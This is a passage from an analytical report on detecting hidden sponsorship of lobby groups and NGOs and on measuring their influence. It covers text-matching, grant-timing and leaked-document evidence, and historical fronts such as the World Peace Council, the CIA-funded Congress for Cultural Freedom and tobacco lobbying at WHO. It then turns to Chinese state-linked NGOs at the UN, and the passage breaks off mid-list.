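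Paraphrasing defeats this method, and language models have made paraphrasing very easy. Researchers can compare meaning instead of wording. *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2024) does this with lobby groups' position papers and speeches by members of the European Parliament. But comparing meaning will also match people who hold the same opinion and have never met.

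AI drafting is another innocent explanation for similar submissions. *DOCKET* (2026) tested how well language models write comments on proposed American regulations when told which kind of group to speak for. With OpenAI's GPT models, the assigned identity changed the claims in the comments by at most 2.2 points. The models agreed most with government and industry. A charity that drafts its submission with a chatbot could therefore sound like an industry association without having spoken to one.

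Dates can help, but it means little that two groups commented on the same consultation in the same week, because they had the same deadline. American agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days for comments. Comparing the date of a payment with the date of the recipient's next action is more telling.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) combined the dates and texts of comments on proposed American federal regulations from 2003 to 2016 with records of grants to nonprofits from foundations linked to the largest American companies. A nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it a grant in the preceding year. Their comments were also more alike than other pairs of comments on the same rule. The economists checked that the two sides were not using similar words to argue opposite cases.

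Some companies and nonprofits share interests whether or not one funds the other. To allow for this, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself at different times. A nonprofit was more likely to comment alongside a company soon after receiving a grant from it than at other times, and its comments were then more similar to the company's.

The economists consider two explanations. Nonprofits may sell their comments, changing what they write in return for money. Or the company may look for a nonprofit that already agrees with it on the rule and fund it to speak, which the economists call facilitation. Facilitation could explain the whole pattern only if companies timed their grants very precisely, since the similarity increased after a grant even within a narrow range of issues. The economists admit that such timing is possible, and they point out that facilitation can also mislead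 a regulator who doesn't know about the grant, as the secret subsidy did in Lyon and Maxwell's permit hearing.

This pattern is strong evidence that corporate grants and nonprofits' comments are connected, but it cannot show that any particular nonprofit took instructions, because it is an average over many pairs. A donor could also obscure the pattern by giving steadily for years, so that no grant stands out just before a comment.

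Social media platforms hold the best records for proving astroturfing on their services. A platform can see which devices and internet addresses people use to log in, and which phone numbers and payment cards they have registered. If 50 supposedly unconnected citizens all post from one office, the platform has good evidence that somebody is coordinating them. Providers of AI models hold similar records and can also see the text that users requested. OpenAI could draw on this kind of information when it banned accounts in 2026. Operators can hide their location, or they can hire a contractor abroad, so that the records may identify only the contractor and not the client. Outsiders usually have to trust the platform's conclusion, because publishing the underlying data would expose users' private information.

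### Insiders and compelled documents

All these methods work from the outside and rarely reveal more than funding. Evidence of direction and intent usually comes from people or documents inside the organisation. Bertrand and colleagues quote a leaked 2010 email from an executive at Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, about groups that would argue against banning it. The executive wrote that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background", because readers who noticed the company's involvement would believe the material less. The email is better evidence of a wish to conceal than thousands of comments that resemble one another.

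An insider who reports hidden sponsorship may be mistaken, hold a grudge or generalise from a single project. Investigators therefore look for documents or a second witness. A sponsor can reduce the risk of exposure by telling very few people and putting nothing in writing.

Courts and legislatures can force an organisation to hand over its files. Five decades of American lawsuits have opened the records of tobacco, chemical and fossil fuel companies, among others, and a library at the University of California, San Francisco holds about 150 million pages of them. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a tool for asking a language model questions about these archives. The model receives only the documents the researcher selects, and a separate program checks each quotation against the source.

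Researchers can also use the tool to compare internal documents with the interests that scientists declare in journals. In 2010 the British pathologist Colin Berry published a paper casting doubt on a link between the weedkiller paraquat and Parkinson's disease. In a confidential slide deck from 2009, the manufacturer Syngenta described consulting "independent" scientists under the guidance of Berry and a colleague, and said their conclusions would be published in 2010. Akselrad and Proctor write that Berry failed to disclose this work. The slides establish a tie that readers should have known about, although they don't show that Syngenta told Berry what to conclude. Proctor discloses that he testifies as an expert for people suing cigarette companies.

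Firms that expect a lawsuit write more carefully. In 1970 the American federal courts widened the range of documents that one side can demand from the other. Cigarette makers came to require guarded language in memos, and the industry's lawyers organised seminars on "caution in writing". Akselrad and Proctor use the term "eavescasting" for writing an internal memo with a future court in mind. Such writing easily misleads language models. In one test on Exxon's employee magazines, a model's output described the company as having taken climate seriously as a physical phenomenon, although historians have documented Exxon's campaign to undermine climate science.

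Documents obtained through legal compulsion usually become available long after the decisions they concern. They also come only from organisations within a court's jurisdiction, and a judge in one country can seldom obtain files from another country's foreign ministry. Investigators of state-backed intermediaries in AI diplomacy must therefore rely more often on leaks and public records.

### What agreement and funding add up to

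Without a leaked email, an investigator has to combine weaker signs. The following calculation, with invented numbers, shows how far that can take her.

In a hypothetical forum of 100 NGOs, 10 are fronts for a certain government. Fronts back the government's line 95 per cent of the time, while independent NGOs back it 50 per cent of the time for reasons of their own. On average, 9.5 fronts and 45 independent NGOs will therefore agree with the government on a given question. If an investigator knows only that an NGO agrees, the probability that it is a front is 9.5 out of 54.5, or about 17 per cent. The probability was already 10 per cent before she knew the NGO's position, so she has learned very little from its agreement.

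Suppose she then reads the accounts. Sixty per cent of the fronts get most of their income from the state, but only 5 per cent of the independent NGOs do. Among the NGOs that agree with the government, 5.7 fronts and 2.25 independent NGOs will have such funding, so the probability that an NGO with both traits is a front is 5.7 out of 7.95, or about 72 per cent. Funding raises her estimate much more than agreement did because majority state funding is 12 times as common among fronts as among independent NGOs, while agreement is less than twice as common. But if she accused every NGO that agreed and had majority state funding, more than a quarter of her accusations would be false.

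The result depends heavily on how many fronts there are to begin with:

| Fronts among the 100 NGOs | Probability of a front, given agreement | Given agreement and majority state funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 17% | 72% |
| 50 | 66% | 96% |

The probability also depends on how common state funding is among independent NGOs. In a country where 30 per cent of them live mainly on public money, it would fall from 72 per cent to 30 per cent.

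The calculation also assumes that, within each group, NGOs that agree with the government are no more likely to receive its money than those that oppose it. But governments, like the companies in the facilitation story, often prefer to fund people who agree with them. In the extreme case, all 4.5 of the state-funded independent NGOs would be among the 45 that agree, and the probability would be 5.7 out of 10.2, or about 56 per cent. An investigator makes a similar mistake if she counts a director's ministry job and the ministry's grant as two separate signs, when the director may have heard about the grant through the job.

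These numbers are a reason for caution about ICIJ's method, which could classify an NGO as a GONGO based on its pro-China statements alone. CECC's staff say that a sympathetic submission does not imply any particular relationship with the Chinese government.

### Did the body change the outcome?

Even a confession from the sponsor would not show whether the front had any influence. To measure influence, political scientists often begin with preference attainment, which compares what a group asked for with what it got. If an institute makes ten requests about a summit declaration and the final text includes seven, its score is 70 per cent. But if the host's first draft already contained six of those seven, the institute added at most one, although it may have stopped somebody from deleting the others.

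An organisation can score highly for lobbying success without any effort. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) surveyed interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted, even when they lobbied little. These are the leaders' own perceptions, but they fit the idea that governments look after economically important interests without being asked. If governments treat a large AI company this way, its front group will appear successful whatever the group does.

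Process tracing examines a single decision in detail. The researcher sets out each step by which a paper could have changed a text: an official read the paper, proposed new wording because of it, and persuaded colleagues to accept the wording. For each step, she looks for evidence that would be unlikely to exist if the step had not happened, such as a note by the official crediting the paper. She then does the same for rival explanations.

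The EU's rules for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, show how hard hidden sponsorship is to prove. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the December 2023 deal on the EU's AI Act a major victory for big technology companies. The EU then drew up a code of practice to help developers comply with the Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper in early 2025. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* covers a report in which the same group and its ally LobbyControl argued that the companies had structural advantages from early in the process. Birhane and colleagues write that the code became weaker at each stage, until its protections for human rights were optional.

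The sequence fits the claim that lobbying weakened the code. It would look much the same if the European Commission had wanted a lighter code anyway, and Birhane and colleagues themselves report that the Commission's president has called for deregulation. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need internal records showing what officials intended before they heard from the companies. Meta was also lobbying in its own name. If a company instead used an undisclosed intermediary, the researcher would also have to trace its influence through a link that the participants were trying to hide.

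Comparing successive drafts allows a more systematic test. For some of its regulations, the European Commission publishes an approved draft, takes comments for four weeks and then adopts a final version. *Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart 2024) collected 482 of these regulations and 129,153 comments, identified the legally binding passages that had changed, and looked for comments that had requested those changes. It used plagiarism detection, which is easy to check but misses paraphrases, and then the language model GPT-4, which is more flexible but harder to inspect. Among similar comments, those from organisations that had met senior Commission officials were 25 per cent more likely to succeed. Both methods supported this finding.

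Bertrand and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the United States. When a company's recent grantees also commented on a rule, the agency was more likely to cite the company, and its discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment. Logeart objects that American agencies do not systematically publish a comparable draft before they take comments, so the researchers could not account for how close the agency's position already was to the company's. Citations are also an uncertain sign of influence, because agencies may cite a comment mainly to protect themselves in court. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

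Published drafts only partly solve this problem, because the first draft may already reflect private lobbying, and several groups may have requested the same change. If the sponsor and the forum agreed from the start, the text never changes and the measured influence is zero, even though an intermediary's paper might have given officials a respectable reason to keep wording that others wanted to remove. Preference attainment errs the other way in this case by crediting the intermediary with the whole text. Some researchers therefore combine methods. Ghodsy (2025), a master's thesis on the EU's media freedom law, used preference attainment, process tracing and reputational analysis, which draws on participants' judgements of who was influential.

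### Studies of AI policy texts

Researchers have started to apply these tools to AI policy, mostly in the United States, where agencies publish the comments they receive. The think tank IFP used AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 public submissions on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and put them in a searchable database. Kim (2025) used language models to infer interest groups' positions on bills in Congress from their lobbying reports. Such work makes it much easier to find organisations that agree, but agreement is the weakest of the five levels.

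Tran and colleagues gathered 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI, and used language models to extract and classify the sources that each comment cited. Companies cited fewer sources than most other organisations, although earlier research had warned that well-funded participants could gain an advantage by swamping regulators with technical material. At equal length, comments from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many citations as those from companies, and comments from universities had 2.4 times as many. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies write informally and their associations supply the legal argument.

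One interest could plausibly reach a regulator in two forms this way, but the study does not test whether companies and associations coordinated or record which policies each comment supported. The automated extraction was weakest on authors' affiliations, the detail that matters most for attribution. The model found only about 65 per cent of them in the test documents.

Some commenters cannot be traced. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in three countries, counts 161 individuals among the respondents in Australia, 47 of them anonymous. Most of the anonymous ones were probably ordinary citizens who wanted privacy, but nobody can check this from the published record.

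Other studies describe how the AI industry exerts influence but do not try to measure the effect. Birhane and colleagues read 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of mechanisms that can help companies capture regulation, or bend it to their own interests. They state that the study does not quantify how much capture occurs, and their count depends on what journalists chose to report. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and ten named the capture of academic research. These answers can help an investigator decide where to look, but an expert's belief that companies influence universities does not identify a particular body as a front.

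A more direct test would be to match the commenters in Tran and colleagues' collection to their donors, as Bertrand and colleagues did for earlier regulations, and see whether the commenters' views on AI moved closer to a company's after that company gave them a grant. For an AI summit, researchers would first need the host to publish the submissions and the successive drafts of the declaration.

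## What do older cases with opened records show?

Historians can read many of the private files behind some older campaigns, while those behind AI summits are still closed. In the early Cold War, the Soviet Union and the CIA each ran a front organisation for intellectuals, and tobacco companies later used several fronts against the World Health Organization (WHO). At the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, by contrast, Soviet scientists took part openly as Soviet scientists, and they may have brought home arguments that changed their government's policy.

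### The World Peace Council and the Stockholm Appeal

In March 1950 an international committee of peace campaigners met in Stockholm and issued a short petition, the Stockholm Appeal. It demanded a ban on atomic weapons, enforced by strict international control, and declared that any government that used them first would be committing a crime against humanity. The committee renamed itself the World Peace Council later that year. Its president, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a French Nobel laureate in chemistry and a communist.

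The appeal suited the Soviet Union, which had tested its first atomic bomb only the previous August and had far fewer bombs than the United States. But people who had read about Hiroshima had reason to sign it without instructions from Moscow.

The committee's origins are better evidence of control, because it was set up by the Cominform, through which Moscow coordinated European communist parties. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999) lists the council among the front groups that the Soviets founded after the war, although Warner wrote as a CIA historian and the CIA was hardly neutral. According to *World Peace Council*, an online encyclopaedia article on doc.surf, a department of the Soviet party's Central Committee directed the council through the Soviet Peace Committee, while the council presented itself as the voice of the world's "peace loving peoples". If that account is right, the party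 directed the council and the council concealed it.

Proof took decades because outsiders could not read the Soviet party's files until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The American scholar W. E. B. Du Bois chaired the Peace Information Center, which promoted the appeal in the United States for six months in 1950. The US government prosecuted him and four colleagues for failing to register as foreign agents, but a judge acquitted them in 1951 because prosecutors had not shown that the centre acted for a foreign body.

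The organisers claimed 273,470,566 signatures, including the entire adult population of the Soviet Union. According to the Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*, 18 million Poles, nearly every adult in the country, signed within two months. These totals show how well a one-party state could organise its citizens, but are weak evidence of what those citizens thought.

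Campaigners in freer countries had to persuade people, and they sought credibility by association where they could. An American petition form from the Campaign Committee for the World Peace Appeal (1950) quoted Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, as blessing everyone "who works for peace". The form presented this as a comment on the committee behind the appeal, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention a committee.

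No nuclear power gave up its weapons in response. The council also lost influence over peace movements outside the communist countries because of its loyalty to Moscow. When it planned a congress in Sheffield in 1950, the British government refused entry to many delegates. Only 500 of an expected 2,000 took part, and the organisers moved the congress to Warsaw. According to a version of the same encyclopaedia article on Knowledge (XXG), the Soviet Peace Committee itself considered the council a "spent force" by the mid-1980s, though it kept funding it until 1991.

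A norm against using nuclear weapons did develop, and no country has used one in war since 1945. The appeal may have helped by presenting first use as a crime to a huge audience. But governments also feared retaliation, and the public had other reasons to be horrified by the bomb, so it is very hard to tell how much the appeal contributed.

### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

The CIA used the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which anti-communist intellectuals launched in West Berlin in June 1950, to counter Soviet peace campaigns. The Congress held conferences and published magazines on politics and literature, the best known being *Encounter* in London. By 1960 it had committees in 19 countries and links to 16 journals.

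Warner wrote the history of this operation for CIA staff, and the agency released it in 2025 with many passages blacked out. He writes that the CIA created the Congress and supplied most of its budget. Some of the money passed through the Farfield Foundation, a supposedly private charity. Michael Josselson, who ran the Congress's Paris office, was a CIA agent.

Josselson did not make every writer follow American policy. In 1953 the Congress asked President Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom an American court had sentenced to death for passing atomic secrets to Moscow. It later protested against racial segregation at the University of Alabama. According to the CIA's history, Josselson thought that such statements did no harm and made the Congress look honest. He also held left-wing views and seems to have meant what he said. An observer who treated criticism of the United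 States as evidence of independence would have been wrong about who ran the Congress.

The American branch was harder to manage. In 1952 its members argued in public over Joseph McCarthy, the senator leading a campaign against alleged communists. Frank Wisner, a senior CIA official, called the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. and urged him to calm the dispute, but it continued. The CIA eventually stopped funding the branch, which suspended its activities in 1957.

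The Congress's writers knew varying amounts about the CIA's role. CIA officers briefed the philosopher Sidney Hook in 1952. Walter Laqueur, who edited one of the journals, later recalled that he had not known, "nor did I try very hard to find out". Irving Kristol, an editor of *Encounter*, dismissed the rumours because he thought the CIA concentrated on espionage. The critic Norman Podhoretz had also heard them but saw no point in asking, since anyone who knew the truth would have had to deny it. Many foreign members assumed that the money was American and, according to the CIA's history, tacitly excused it as an awkward but necessary contribution to freedom.

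The CIA benefited when writers did not know of its sponsorship, because those who believed in the cause could speak for it sincerely. In 1957 the Congress for Cultural Freedom helped send a group of American writers, including John Steinbeck and Ralph Ellison, to a conference in Tokyo, and then took credit for weakening neutralism among Japanese intellectuals.

Proof of the CIA's role emerged in stages. In April 1966 the *New York Times* linked the Congress to the agency's secret funding network. Schlesinger, Kristol and other prominent supporters publicly defended the Congress's independence, and the CIA ended its support that September, when the Ford Foundation was taking over the funding. In February 1967 the magazine *Ramparts*, working from an insider's tip, exposed CIA funding of an American student association. Its reporters traced the money to foundations with no visible source of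 income, and newspapers followed the same trail to Farfield. In May Thomas Braden, who had run the responsible CIA division, wrote that the agency had placed agents in the Congress's office and at *Encounter*. Reporters had established the CIA's funding from outside, but the evidence that it also directed the Congress came from a former insider, about 17 years after the Congress began.

The deception harmed people who had not arranged it. In Uganda, an editor linked to the Congress was jailed as "a CIA agent", and in Japan, another editor's house was firebombed. Stephen Spender, one of *Encounter*'s founders, resigned. In March 1967, a panel appointed by President Johnson recommended that no federal agency should secretly fund American educational or voluntary organisations. The National Endowment for Democracy, which funds groups openly, was not set up until 1983.

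In its own history, the CIA judges the Congress a success, partly because few serious observers in 1967 still believed that communism had advanced culture. But the agency was evaluating its own program, and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 had given intellectuals a strong reason to change their minds without help from *Encounter*. Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus* argues that the CIA promoted and manipulated views that already existed on the anti-Stalinist left. If so, the money helped some people reach a wider audience without changing what they believed. The Congress also sought no particular international rule, so its effect on norms is even harder to judge than its effect on opinion.

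### The Pugwash conferences

The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat founded the Pugwash conferences in 1957 to bring together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Some Americans distrusted the conferences from the start. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) includes a chapter by the historian Paul Rubinson on the American scientists who attended, with the phrase "Communist conclaves" in its title.

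The suspicion had some basis, since Soviet participants answered to their Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party and were expected to represent their country's position. At the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow, they argued for general disarmament and an end to nuclear tests, as party guidelines required. In a 1982 letter discussed in *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov complained that Soviet delegates behaved as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". *Party, Peers, Publicity*, a study by the historian Fabian Lüscher, describes the early Soviet members less severely, as people with "overlapping loyalties".

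The archives support the conclusion that the Soviet government directed its delegation to Pugwash, but not that it directed Pugwash as a whole. Its control over the delegation was only slightly concealed, because other participants knew the delegates were Soviet and could guess that they needed permission to attend. The delegates' exact instructions became available only when the archives opened about three decades later.

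Pugwash is said to have changed Soviet thinking on missile defence. If one side builds a defence against nuclear missiles, the other has a reason to build more missiles to get through it. British Pugwash (2025) recounts that at a 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued that his country should have such a defence. Eight years later, the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, agreeing to limit their defences.

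In between, scientists from the two countries kept meeting, at Pugwash and in a smaller study group on disarmament. A participant list published by the National Security Archive shows Millionshchikov as the study group's Soviet chairman. He was also vice-chairman of the Soviet Academy and head of its Pugwash committee. The American side included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. Each side had members who could take an argument back to their own government.

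The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits this channel with helping to change the Soviet position. His evidence was unusually good because he worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy, the party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. Writing for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, he claimed only to have learned "something of the impact" of Pugwash on Soviet policy, and acknowledged that later research on the Soviet side was much richer.

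Soviet leaders could have changed their minds for other reasons and then let their scientists announce the change. A missile defence was expensive and might not have worked, and the leaders also had to consider what the Americans would build in reply. The order of events fits either account.

Participants also tend to overrate their own influence. In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists announced that it had persuaded Soviet negotiators to adopt its approach to "Star Wars", President Reagan's missile defence programme. Its director had been recommending the approach since 1985, sometimes in lectures in Moscow. His advice came first, but that alone doesn't show that the negotiators took the approach from him. British Pugwash has a similar stake in the story of the 1972 treaty.

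If Evangelista is right, the Soviet delegates would have come to promote their government's position and ended up taking an American argument back to it. Their closeness to the state may have helped, because a government is more likely to listen to scientists it has vetted than to foreign campaigners.

### Tobacco companies at the World Health Organization

Tobacco companies left the most detailed record, in files that American lawsuits opened. In 1999 WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, asked a committee led by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner to search the files for attempts to influence WHO. The committee's findings, in WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), begin with a meeting in Boca Raton, Florida, in November 1988. There, senior Philip Morris executives drew up a plan in which they listed 26 threats to the industry, with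 WHO's anti-smoking programme first.

Much of the plan relied on other organisations. The International Tobacco Growers' Association claimed to represent local farmers, but tobacco companies funded it and directed its work. In one document, a company called it a "front for our third world lobby activities at WHO". Philip Morris also used groups such as Libertad and the New York Society for International Affairs to reach health ministers and UN delegates. It pressed the International Chamber of Commerce, a genuine business organisation, to lobby WHO's governing assembly.

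Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer, ran the Institute for International Health and Development. He wrote newspaper articles, usually timed for WHO's annual assembly, arguing that WHO had the wrong priorities. He did not mention any tobacco funding in them. In 1990 he joined a committee of the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas. According to the documents, he billed British American Tobacco (BAT) a monthly consulting fee during at least part of his time on the committee.

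A 1991 BAT document claimed that Dietrich had persuaded the regional office to drop tobacco from its priorities for the year. An official there told the committee that Dietrich had no influence on tobacco policy. Dietrich denied being paid by the industry for his work or knowingly taking part in its projects. The papers are strong evidence of funding and concealment, but BAT's staff had an obvious reason to exaggerate what their money had achieved.

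The companies also wanted governments to make their case for them. From about 1980 they told delegates from poorer countries that tobacco control was a rich countries' concern that would ruin farmers. In 1992 they celebrated when WHO's assembly adopted a resolution known as the "Malawi Resolution". It led to a new UN contact point for tobacco issues, which closed before achieving anything notable. Some delegates may have needed little persuasion, since tobacco was an important export for countries such as Malawi. The committee urged WHO to address these countries' legitimate economic worries.

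Proof of what the companies had done emerged about 12 years after the Boca Raton meeting and about 20 years after they began their campaign in poorer countries. *Tobacco in Australia* attributes the release of the documents to a 1998 legal settlement. The record was still incomplete, because most of the available papers ended in the mid-1990s and some important attachments were missing. According to NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*, Philip Morris and BAT replied that the committee had misrepresented their past activities.

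The committee concluded that some of the tactics had worked and others had failed, but in several cases it could not tell. It believed that the companies had slowed tobacco control and caused significant harm, but it could not measure how much. The norm eventually moved against the companies when WHO's members adopted a tobacco treaty in 2003, with a rule to protect health policy from the industry. When the committee's report appeared, Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking* had expected it to help WHO win support for such a treaty. Exposure did not end the practice, and in 2013 Zeltner said that little had changed, as Ngo (2013) reported in *Author Cites Persistent Tobacco Industry Attempts To Influence WHO*.

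### Control and effect compared

| Case | What the evidence shows | Time until proof | Did the norm move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Peace Council | Direction and concealment | About 40 years | No ban on nuclear weapons; a norm against their use grew, for many reasons |
| Congress for Cultural Freedom | Direction and concealment | About 17 years | Opinion turned against Soviet communism; no particular rule was at issue |
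| Pugwash | Direction of the Soviet delegates, whose nationality was open | About 30 years for their instructions | Yes, on missile defence; the size of Pugwash's contribution is uncertain |
| Tobacco companies at WHO | Direction and concealment for the growers' association; funding and concealment for Dietrich | 12 to 20 years | Probably delayed, then moved against the companies |

Tighter control did not bring more influence. The World Peace Council followed Moscow so closely that many Western listeners discounted it. The CIA allowed writers at the Congress more freedom, and the Congress kept its reputation among intellectuals until its CIA funding became public. This contrast partly fits Abbott and colleagues' prediction that authoritarian governments prefer to command and democracies to encourage, though the CIA also made sure its own agent ran the office. The best evidence of a change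 in government policy comes from Pugwash, where the sponsor was the least hidden and may itself have been the one persuaded.

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when researchers know about three of them because the secrecy failed. A front that was never exposed by a defector, a lawsuit or a government's collapse would still look independent today, and it might have been more effective than any of these four.

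If proof takes as long as it did for the tobacco companies, firm evidence about who directed whom at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety would emerge between 2035 and 2043, by which time delegates will have settled many of the norms.

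## How do state-linked NGOs gain a voice at the United Nations?

An NGO that wants to address the UN Human Rights Council must first declare how much money it receives from governments and whether any government officials help to run it. In principle, this reveals its ties to a state before it is admitted. Diplomats, including some who work for the governments concerned, then judge its answers.

### Getting in

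The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) grants NGOs consultative status under Article 71 of the UN Charter. Representatives of NGOs with this status receive passes to UN buildings. They cannot vote, but they can speak and submit written statements at the Human Rights Council and host side events, which are talks and exhibitions held alongside official meetings.

The rules come from an ECOSOC resolution of 1996. An applicant must have a democratically adopted constitution and aims that fit the UN Charter, and it must disclose its sources of funding. CECC's staff point out that an applicant's members must also control its policies through votes or some other open procedure, and that any members appointed by a government must not interfere with what the organization says. On paper, the resolution therefore doesn't exclude a body for having state funding or officials on its board, but it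 does exclude one that takes instructions on what to say.

Applicants send their charter, registration certificate and latest accounts. UN staff do basic checks and pass the papers to the Committee on NGOs, which consists of 19 countries that ECOSOC elects for four-year terms. The members for 2023 to 2026 include China, Cuba, India, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. ICIJ classed half of the committee's members over the past ten years as authoritarian, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index.

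Most of the committee's work is quick. In a United Nations transcript of one session, the chair reads out an NGO's name, asks for comments, hears none and declares that the committee recommends it. If a member asks a question, the chair sends it to the applicant and moves on to the next name. The application then waits, often until the next session, since the committee meets only twice a year. When the reply arrives, another member can ask a new question. A government can therefore keep an NGO out without voting against it or giving a reason.

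*China's Efforts to Block Civil Society Access to the United Nations* (Viana David, 2025) covers nine sessions of the UN's Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations from 2020 to 2024. The committee considered applications 5,332 times, including repeat considerations of the same NGO, and deferred them 2,977 times. China was responsible for 566 of these deferrals, or 19 per cent, and its share reached 27 per cent in 2024. Viana David is a party to the dispute because he works for the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva organisation that trains activists and whose speeches Chinese diplomats have tried to interrupt. But ISHR took the figures from sessions it monitored and from the committee's own records. ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2025 resumed session* (2025) lists 614 applications, 356 of them left over from earlier sessions.

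Most of China's questions were about activities and funding, but at least 15 NGOs have waited seven years or more, and many of them work on human rights in North Korea or the Middle East. China has held up others over Taiwan. In January 2023 it delayed the Colombian Association of Psychologists because of how an online article referred to the island. The World Uyghur Congress, which represents a mostly Muslim people from China's Xinjiang region, applied in 2019, but its application didn't reach the committee. UN staff replied that the group promoted an independent state on Chinese territory, contrary to the UN Charter.

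The United States uses the same tactic. It asked applicants based in China 78 questions over the same nine sessions, which China's delegates regularly point out when others complain about deferrals. Some of the questions countries ask are directly relevant to the 1996 resolution. Britain, for example, asked a foundation linked to China's Ministry of Natural Resources how it could "remain non-governmental". Such questions have only slowed these applicants down. According to ICIJ, the number of Chinese NGOs with consultative status has almost doubled since 2018.

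ECOSOC can overrule its committee, and it has done so in two votes that the United States requested, admitting 16 NGOs. One of them, the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, had waited more than 15 years.

### Speaking time

Few Chinese NGOs spoke at the Human Rights Council before 2019. The first row of this table is ICIJ's count of all Chinese NGOs on the speakers' lists, and the other two are Viana David's counts for those he considers government-organized NGOs (GONGOs).

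| | 2018 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations on the speakers' lists | 3 | 33 | 11-fold |
| Registrations to speak | 13 | 289 | 22-fold |
| Statements delivered | 5 | 82 | 16-fold |

ICIJ reports that the number of Chinese NGOs listed as speakers rose "more than twentyfold" over these years. That figure must refer to appearances on the lists, because the number of organisations rose only elevenfold. ICIJ took its speaker data from ISHR, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

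In 2024, about one NGO statement in 25 came from a Chinese government-organised NGO (GONGO). These speakers concentrate on the debates that matter most to Beijing. The UN Human Rights Council reviews every country's human rights record every few years through the Universal Periodic Review. When it adopted the results of China's review in June 2024, NGOs shared ten speaking slots. Twenty-six Chinese GONGOs registered and five got to speak, taking half the slots that critics could have used. One speaker, representing the Beijing Crafts Council and another association, praised the state's support for handicrafts and complained about people who "smear our efforts".

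Viana David found no statement by these organisations between 2018 and 2024 that criticised China's human rights practices. They have also sided with China in disputes with other countries. In a debate on toxic substances in September 2023, three in ten NGO speakers came from Chinese GONGOs, and they condemned Japan for releasing water from the Fukushima nuclear plant.

In 2020 China's Foreign Ministry said that it had "vigorously supported and guided" domestic NGOs to go global at the UN, and since 2021 provincial and municipal governments have run seminars on how to apply for consultative status. By its own account, then, the government has at least orchestrated the NGOs' participation. Video statements, which the Council introduced during the pandemic, also made it much cheaper to take part.

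The speeches probably don't persuade many people. A Western diplomat told ISHR that the groups' support for the authorities is "not discreet, therefore not convincing", and a diplomat from a developing country called the groups very easy to identify. Two anonymous diplomats are a small sample, though, and the Chilean politicians Cruz describes were influenced by groups they said they distrusted. Even a GONGO that persuades no one can still take a speaking slot that a critic wanted.

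### Watching critics

Activists also accuse some of these organisations of intimidation. During China's review in January 2024, people with NGO badges photographed Tibetan and Uyghur campaigners in the queue, according to several people who were there. Sophie Richardson, a former China director at Human Rights Watch, said a man sitting near her photographed her laptop screen and then her face.

Two months later, ISHR arranged a confidential meeting at its office between activists and the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk. Shortly before he was due, four uninvited people arrived, said they were from the "Guangdong Human Rights Association" and asked about the meeting. Two Uyghur activists outside reported that someone in a black van seemed to be photographing them. People matching the visitors' description then got into the van.

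ISHR identified one of the four as Zhou Lulu, a Communist Party branch secretary at a university institute in Guangzhou. Days earlier she had spoken at the Council on behalf of the China Society for Human Rights Studies, the Chinese NGO that appears most often on the speakers' lists. When ICIJ telephoned her, she said she couldn't remember whether she had gone to the office. The UN human rights office told ICIJ that the evidence "raised concerns" but did not meet the threshold for its annual report on reprisals. If ISHR is right about her identity, somebody who knew about a confidential meeting sent a recent speaker for an accredited NGO there or allowed her to go, though nobody has published an instruction from the Chinese state.

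Activists have good reason to fear being photographed. In September 2013 the authorities stopped the campaigner Cao Shunli at Beijing airport on her way to a UN training course in Geneva. She died in March 2014, after months in detention without proper medical care, according to human rights groups. Several activists at the 2024 meeting were no longer willing to enter the UN building, and their absence leaves more speaking time for the government's supporters.

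### How many are GONGOs?

ICIJ's investigation, which it published in 2025, is the most thorough attempt to count them. Its reporters examined all 106 organisations with consultative status in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, which the UN's database lists together under "China". They classed an organisation as a GONGO if it met any one of three criteria:

- It got more than half of its yearly funding from the Chinese state.
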